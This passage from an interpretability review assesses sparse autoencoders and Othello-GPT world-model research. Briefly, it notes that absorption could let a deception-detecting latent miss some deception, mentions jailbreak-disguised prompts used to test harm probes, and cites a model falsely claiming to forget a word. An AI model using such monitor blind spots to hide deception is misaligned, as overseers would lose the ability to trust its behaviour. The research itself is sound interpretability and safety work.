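Later work has not restored the claim that the examples that most strongly activate a neuron reveal its meaning. The 2026 work replaces it with a claim about the neuron's role in the computation, and researchers still dispute whether that makes most neurons "clean". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. These results fit the idea that a neuron's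 effect is easier to identify than the range of inputs that activate it.

In 2021 and 2023, the missing checks were a second dataset and a set of near misses, such as "Thursday" for a neuron that seems to detect days. Near misses would also be a harder test of the 2026 descriptions than random text, especially if the people who choose them have not seen the examples the agents used to write the descriptions.

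## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features

Instead of studying a network neuron by neuron, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that searches the first one's activations for meaningful directions without using labels. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that many of the directions SAEs find are easy to interpret. Many people in the field also hoped that an SAE would list the features the model itself uses. Most tests since then have produced evidence against this, although SAEs still have defenders and some uses.

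### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation x, turns it into a much longer list of numbers f that are mostly zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each entry of f is a latent. Its detector eᵢ and threshold cᵢ determine when it fires, and it then adds its direction dᵢ to the reconstruction x̂. The m directions form the dictionary. Papers often call latents "features", but a latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the model represents.

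Training adjusts the detectors and directions to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + … + fₘ|dₘ|)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of latent activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term measures whether a latent means anything to a person or whether the model uses it, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

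### Anthropic's claims and caveats

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the team looked most closely at one with 4,096. Unlike any single neuron, one of its latents fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active.

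One of the researchers then scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. In parallel, Cunningham and colleagues reported similar findings in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

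Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", but also wrote that the correct number of features might not be well defined. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short public summary, described "machinery that lets us find these units", which readers could easily take to mean that the units already existed in the model.

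In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They warned that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that they had no ground truth to compare the latents with. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

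The stronger reading, that these latents are the model's own features, needs at least the first three of these premises, and the fourth would be a natural consequence:

1. Training the SAE again gives the same latents.
2. The latents are basic units, rather than bundles or fragments of them.
3. They reflect what the model learned, rather than just the text it is processing.
4. They are better than simpler tools at detecting or changing what the model does.

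### Training again with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if pairing by detector and pairing by direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

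SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 percent of their latents on Pythia-160M, where each SAE had about 33,000 latents, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Chance would produce far less agreement, since two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. But most of each dictionary still depended on the seed. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

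Some of the unmatched latents might be noise, and on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones, but others had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other SAE fired on fragments of words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

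Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, whereas they should overlap more if each SAE were simply too small to hold every feature. However, larger dictionaries may need more training, and longer training did increase the overlap. The two SAEs in the headline comparison used TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. SAEs with the older penalty on total activity overlapped more, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent of latents in common.

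Bricken and colleagues had run a related test on Anthropic's 2023 SAEs, which were of the older kind. They trained a second transformer from a different seed, trained an SAE on it, and found the closest counterpart of each latent. The median correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the closest neurons. This supported their claim that many latents recur, but a median correlation doesn't show how many latents lack a counterpart, and several latents could share one match.

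Better training may make SAEs more consistent, but probably not enough to support the premise that they find the model's own features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports that extra data helps less and less, and that SAEs that behave alike can contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way among others to divide up the activations.

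### Splitting, composition and absorption

Bricken and colleagues already knew that latents change with the size of the dictionary. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encoded ordinary text. They called this feature splitting and suggested that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of the same features that a large one shows in detail.

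*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this view by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. If adding a latent from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing something. On GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these fired on "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, about twice as much as the larger one's.

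Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to represent each colour and shape separately, but describing a blue square then takes two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination and activate only that one. The penalty on activity rewards this even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

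To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents and was built for GPT-2 Small. This "meta-SAE" used about four of its 2,304 latents to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

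The decomposition explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" might contain something that its parts leave out. The meta-SAE also has its own penalty, and its parts need not be basic either. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a related failure that is harder to notice. Suppose a model's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for every word that starts with S, and the second is 1 only for the word "short". "Sand" then gives (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

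| Dictionary | Directions | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both latents, at 1 each | 2λ |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | Only the second latent, at √2 | 1.41λ |

In the absorbing dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" must be 0 on "short". A detector of (1, −1) gives 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so training leads to it even though the separate dictionary describes the model correctly. Chanin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one feature appears only together with another, more general one. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently and absorbed one when they did not.

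They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. That latent pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

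Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and changing the dictionary size or the strength of the sparsity penalty did not remove it. This makes monitoring risky, because a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to fire on some kinds of deception, and its top examples would not show the gap. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when their Arabic latent failed to fire on the prefix meaning "the" and another Arabic latent fired instead.

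Better designs may reduce the problem. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries and require each smaller one to reconstruct the activation on its own. A general latent in a small dictionary therefore can't depend on a specific latent found only in the large one to cover its exceptions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that this change had made substantial progress on absorption and composition. Whether latents are basic units is still unsettled. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAEs, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposed a theory of what a basic feature would be.

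### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE's latents could be interpretable because text has structure, regardless of what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They scored automated descriptions of the latents much as OpenAI had scored its descriptions of neurons. The descriptions often scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained models.

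*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title is about the scores, which fits the evidence better. A random network still produces different activations for different tokens, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "nature". "Fires on the word nature" is an accurate description and would score well, but it doesn't show anything the model learned.

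Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting SAE had many single-word latents, including one for "nature". The other latents fired on scattered parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. People could therefore see a difference in the examples that an average score can hide.

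Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a dictionary has thousands of latents for specific pairs of words and a few uninterpretable latents that do most of the reconstruction. This dictionary would get an excellent average interpretability score, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

The objection that random networks test the score more than the latents is therefore largely right. To show that a trained model uses its latents, we need evidence of their effects. An SAE is trained without information about what later layers do with an activation, so a match between when a latent fires and what it does is evidence about the model. Ablating the Arabic latent made Arabic tokens less likely in ordinary Arabic text. This is better evidence than the Golden Gate demonstration, which pushed a latent far beyond its normal range.

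Reconstruction is also a weak test of whether an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied four leading SAE designs to artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance. Templeton and colleagues had reported explaining at least 65 percent of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the recovery rate does not carry over to Claude, but explaining this much variance clearly can't show that an SAE has found the right features.

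### Comparisons with simpler tools

Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with an ordinary linear probe on a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants to cause harm, using Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few latents to do better on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

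They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes with a single latent did not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

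Some of the information was missing from the SAE altogether. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by 0.048 on the new prompts but by only 0.0018 on familiar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

One possible explanation for these results is that the model does not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. Another is that the model does, but the SAE failed to find it. Smith and colleagues could not tell which was correct, but either way the latents were the worse tool for this task. These results and other groups' negative results led them to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

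One of those results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with standard ones on a wide range of datasets. They included conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few examples or wrong labels. On average, logistic regression on the raw activations did better in every condition. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline.

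SAEs have come closer in some comparisons. In an Anthropic study of prompts about misusing biology, SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across the prompt had a slight advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach can beat probes that use a single token but does not systematically beat probes that use attention to combine information across tokens.

*AxBench* (2025) is the best-known comparison for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour through its activations. In its tests of many concepts on two Gemma 2 models, simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

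Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the latents, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that had been poorly labelled. But needing labelled examples removes much of the reason to use SAEs, since someone who has such examples could train a probe or fine-tune the model directly.

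### Finding what nobody has labelled

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2026 position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains the mixed record of SAEs. SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, which most of the negative results concern, but especially good at revealing unknown ones.

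Anthropic's 2023 team found separate latents for different kinds of base64, which nobody on the team had expected. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked at which latents were active when Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and noticed one for internal conflict. When they raised its activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

Smith and colleagues also benefited from SAEs in this way. One of the best latents for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones turned out to detect question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences between the sets, and these corrections probably made the linear probe look better.

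But claims that SAEs help with discovery need baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, for example by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Being useful for discovery is also a weaker claim than the original hope that SAEs would find the model's own features. A latent can suggest a hypothesis about a model even if another training run would not produce that latent, but someone then has to test the hypothesis by other means.

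### The baselines available in 2023 and 2024

The original comparison with neurons still supports Anthropic's narrower claim that SAE latents were easier to interpret than neurons in the models tested. Neurons have since become a stronger baseline, given the 2026 evidence that they can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents. The stronger reading, that SAEs find the model's own features, fails for the SAEs tested so far. In large dictionaries, most latents changed with the random seed, and many latents were neither basic nor reliable. Researchers still disagree about whether better SAEs could find a model's own features, or whether there is a single set to find.

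Simpler tools such as linear probes and prompting existed before 2023, and so did the method of retraining an SAE from another seed. Bricken and colleagues used more controls than many later studies, but when they tested different seeds, they changed the transformer as well as the SAE.

Templeton and colleagues tried simple probes in a few cases. They subtracted the activation on a negative example from the activation on a positive one, using only the handful of examples that had led them to the latent. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model. They wrote that it "remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice", and that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other ways of steering. A probe trained on a few thousand labelled examples, like the one Google DeepMind used a year later, would have been a much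 stronger baseline.

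## Whether a network trained on Othello moves has a model of the board

The rules of a board game determine the state that a network would have to track, so researchers can check a claimed representation against it. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves. They reported that its activations contained the state of the board and that this state influenced its next move. They saw this as evidence that a network trained to predict sequences can learn to represent the process that produces them, instead of memorising "surface statistics".

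In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the squares played does not directly show who holds each square.

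Researchers often call Othello-GPT's representation of the board a world model, but the phrase has at least three meanings:

- Decoding: a simple probe can read the board off the activations.
- Use: changing the board that the probe reads changes the network's predicted moves to fit the new board.
- Equivalence: the network accepts the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different boards.

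A network can satisfy one of these conditions without the others. A probe might decode a board that the network doesn't use, or the network might use its board but represent a different one when the same position is reached by playing the moves in another order.

### The original experiments

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one for each square played. The network had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its input included no rules, colours or information about which squares are neighbours.

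The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time after training on random games, 5.17 percent after training on championship games, and 93.29 percent before any training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For the network trained on random games, the best linear probe misclassified 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 percent for an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent for the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

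A nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board state. The same kind of probe found little in the untrained network, which is a partial control for this. The original paper also tested whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded.

For this test, the researchers chose a position and a disc to flip, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

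Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game could produce, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are a demanding test because the network had never seen a game that reached one. The dispute over subspace patching showed that an edit can work through a pathway the network does not normally use, but such a pathway would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves for so many arbitrary boards.

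### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy with these labels. With the black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0 percent and a nonlinear one 98.7 percent.

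To see why the labels matter, suppose one direction in the activations records who owns the disc on D3, with m = 1 for mine and m = −1 for yours, and another records whose turn it is, with t = 1 for Black and t = −1 for White.

| Disc on D3 | Player to move | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

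A linear probe for mine and yours only has to read m. The disc's colour is the product m × t, which a linear probe cannot compute because it only checks whether a weighted sum, am + bt + c, is positive. Classifying both black discs correctly requires a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which together imply c > 0. The two white discs require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which imply c < 0. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

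The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the game because both players follow the same rules. A network that uses these labels does not need to learn the trapping rule separately for each colour. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To flip a disc, the researchers added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 without an edit. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also achieved near-perfect edits.

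Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the original ones. This is true of the findings that the board state can be decoded from the network's activations and that the network uses it, and their evidence for both is stronger than the original evidence. But the description of the board representation as "nonlinear in an essential way" turned out to reflect the labels the original researchers had chosen, so this part of the claim was reframed.

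### How much a probe could get from the moves alone

Even a successful linear probe might be detecting something simpler than the board. The moves already show which squares are occupied and, apart from passes, who first placed each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well this information predicts the board by training a predictor that uses who placed each disc and when, but does not compute which discs have flipped. It was right on 80 percent of squares with "black" and "white" labels and 81 percent with "mine" and "yours" labels.

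The linear black-and-white probe scored 74 percent in the same test, so where the players put their discs is enough to explain its accuracy. The linear mine-and-yours probe scored 99 percent and closed 92 percent of the gap between the simple predictor and a perfect score, so the network must have computed the effects of flips. A nonlinear black-and-white probe closed only 45 percent of the gap, but Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers had and treats these figures as lower bounds.

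### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot work out the board by replaying a 60-move game one move at a time, as a person could. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied what it does instead in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which they called an interim report. Their best guess was that the network combines many independent rules that each apply to a small part of the board.

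One neuron in an early layer pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. An earlier neuron suppresses it when B4 is empty. This rule is a reasonable guess about which discs the move has captured, but the neuron sometimes fires when it should not, and later layers then have to correct the representation. The rule also does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

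Other neurons help turn the board into a set of legal moves. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each concern a single move recognised 75.2 percent of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a particular move legal almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99. Ablating such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. Similar neurons in the last layer suppressed moves, and ablating them raised the probability of those moves by an average of 15 points. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also learns one compact algorithm. A later automated analysis, described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), found that neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

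Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network takes shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, and more often as the game went on, it sometimes identified every legal move in an earlier layer than the one where it had the whole board right. The researchers suggest that legal moves are easier to predict late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are playable. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these positions, leaving an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore still uses its board late in the game, but probably alongside simpler rules.

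The network can have both a bag of heuristics and a coherent world model, though some researchers contrast the two. The rule about A4, for example, is a heuristic that produces an estimate of the board. The probes and edits show what the network represents and uses, while the neuron study describes how the network computes that representation.

A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* made a related argument. Computing which discs a move flips requires the board state before that move. But a transformer finishes computing the board state at roughly the same layer for every move in the sequence, so it cannot use the finished earlier boards to compute the current one. It has to use partial information, such as estimates that are usually right. One general rule also would not clearly be more efficient than many local ones, because the network would still have to apply it separately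 to each part of the board. Someone replied, agreeing that Othello-GPT may be close to the best its architecture allows.

This defence explains why a transformer might build its board from heuristics, but that board may still be unreliable. Rules that are usually right could produce different boards for two move sequences that lead to the same position.

### Different routes to the same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of inconsistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They treated a game as a finite automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for how each move changes the state. Two sequences of moves that reach the same state must allow the same continuations. If they reach different states, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other, although it may be many moves long.

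Testing only whether the next move is legal can miss such differences. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal if the chosen column is not full. More than 99 percent of moves are legal for a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board.

They therefore proposed two tests based on whole continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that reach the same state and samples 30 continuations from the model after one of them. The model passes if it also gives every token in these continuations a probability above 1 percent after the other sequence. The distinction test takes sequences that reach different states and looks for continuations that distinguish the states. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions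 that the model makes.

Their main example was navigation. They used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate routes as lists of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. They also tested both of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The table compares the new scores with the older measures. The probe results are from a linear probe for the taxi models and the best nonlinear probe for Othello.

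| Training data | Legal next token | State decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model failed the compression test half the time, even though a probe could almost always read its current location. To visualize this inconsistency, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of the model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real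 one, so the model's mistakes were more than occasional errors in following a correct map.

How much an inconsistent map harmed a model's routes depended on its training data. Without detours, 99 percent of the shortest-route model's routes were valid, but only 8 percent were valid when the researchers replaced 10 percent of its turns with random legal ones. The same change did not harm the random-walk model's routes, and 74 percent of them were still valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns.

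The Othello results differed between networks. The network trained on random games scored almost perfectly, and at least 96 percent of its games remained legal at every rate of detours. Nanda and colleagues and Lin and colleagues studied this network, so the 2024 tests support the claim that it has a world model. The network trained on championship games did very badly. When random legal moves replaced 10 percent of its choices, only 5 percent of its games were legal throughout.

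A compression score of zero may make the championship network look worse than it is. Experts choose good moves rather than arbitrary legal ones, and the order of the opening moves might reveal something about a player's style or plans. A network could therefore predict expert play more accurately by giving different probabilities after two routes to the same board. Yet a pair of routes fails the test if a move's probability is 1.1 percent after one and 0.9 percent after the other. The detour results are harder to explain this way because the network made illegal moves.

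### What the network carries over to a new task

A network might treat move sequences that lead to the same board alike when predicting moves, but ignore the board when it learns another task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another from limited data.

They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move sequences, and checked which labels it predicted for new ones. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises from the board, it should always give the same label to sequences that reach the same board, and its labels for sequences that reach different boards should match only by chance. Scores for the first property (respecting state) and the second (distinguishing state) run from 0 (uninformative)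 to 1 (perfect).

| Transformer | Respects the board | Distinguishes boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer better at treating equivalent sequences alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Some other designs did get better at treating equivalent sequences alike. Mamba, a type of recurrent network, rose from 0.303 to 0.682 on that measure, but its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.929 to 0.728.

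In every architecture, the trained networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The networks seemed to have kept the information they needed for the original task.

The paper's best-known example concerns planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters trained on 10 million simulated sequences and predicted planetary positions extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should follow Newton's law:

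F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

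A network could predict an orbit from its shape without representing force, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The force test alone might therefore require something the network did not need to learn. But the network also generalised poorly when the new task was a simple function of masses, positions and velocities, so the problem was not limited to force.

The Othello result is harder to apply to the original network. Vafa and colleagues trained their own transformer, with 12 layers instead of eight. Their paper says in one place that about 90 percent of its predictions were legal moves, and in another that nearly 100 percent were. Fine-tuning also changes a network's weights, and a network can fit random labels using any information that separates the 100 examples, such as the most recent move. It could use a representation of the board in ordinary play and still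 learn these labels from something else. Vafa and colleagues say they study how a model learns, rather than what it already represents.

### Definitions, replications and work from 2026

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three of the researchers behind the original and linear-probe papers, say that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified state of the world. They count the model as learned only if no equally simple function can get the same state directly from the input. Garg's comparison with disc placement addresses a similar concern.

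This definition is based on whether the board can be decoded from the network, with interventions as a further check that the network uses that information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out behaviour. They note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and they see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. They also don't require the network to simulate what a move would do. Their definition and the 2024 tests can therefore give different results for the same network without either being wrong.

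Replications mostly support the claims that the board can be decoded from the network's activations and that the network uses this information to predict moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples, and very similar board features across the models. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes chess studies in which linear probes decoded the pieces and editing the represented board changed the predicted moves as expected. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as an example of a system that has learned a hidden model of a game's rules and state. None of these results shows that a network trained on strategic games would pass the equivalence tests.

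Cao and colleagues found that the network trained on random games gives more total probability to illegal moves as a game goes on, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. This figure is not directly comparable to the original error rate of 0.01 percent, which counted only the network's top prediction. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

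*MetaOthello*, by Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), defines a family of games with the same board and moves but different starting positions, rules for legal moves or rules for flipping discs. The same sequence of moves can produce different board positions in different games. Researchers can use these games to study how one network handles several sets of rules.

### Refuted, reframed and contested

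The network trained on random games has a world model in all three senses, apart from small errors and possible shortcuts late in the game. Its representation is linear when the labels are "mine" and "yours", which reframes the original description. For the championship network, the 2024 tests refute the stronger claim that it consistently treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, although a probe can decode most of its board. Researchers still disagree about whether a board built from local heuristics counts as a "world model", and whether a network must also use the board to generalise to new tasks to have one.

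Li and colleagues could have found the difference between the two networks in 2022 by comparing each network's predictions after different move sequences that reached the same board. They had both networks and could generate as many games as they liked. Using probes, they found the board harder to decode in the championship network, but this result did not suggest that the network would fail the comparison so completely. Researchers still need to run the 2025 inductive-bias test on the original random-game network, whose board representation has already been decoded and edited.

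## Whether networks that learn modular addition all learn the same algorithm

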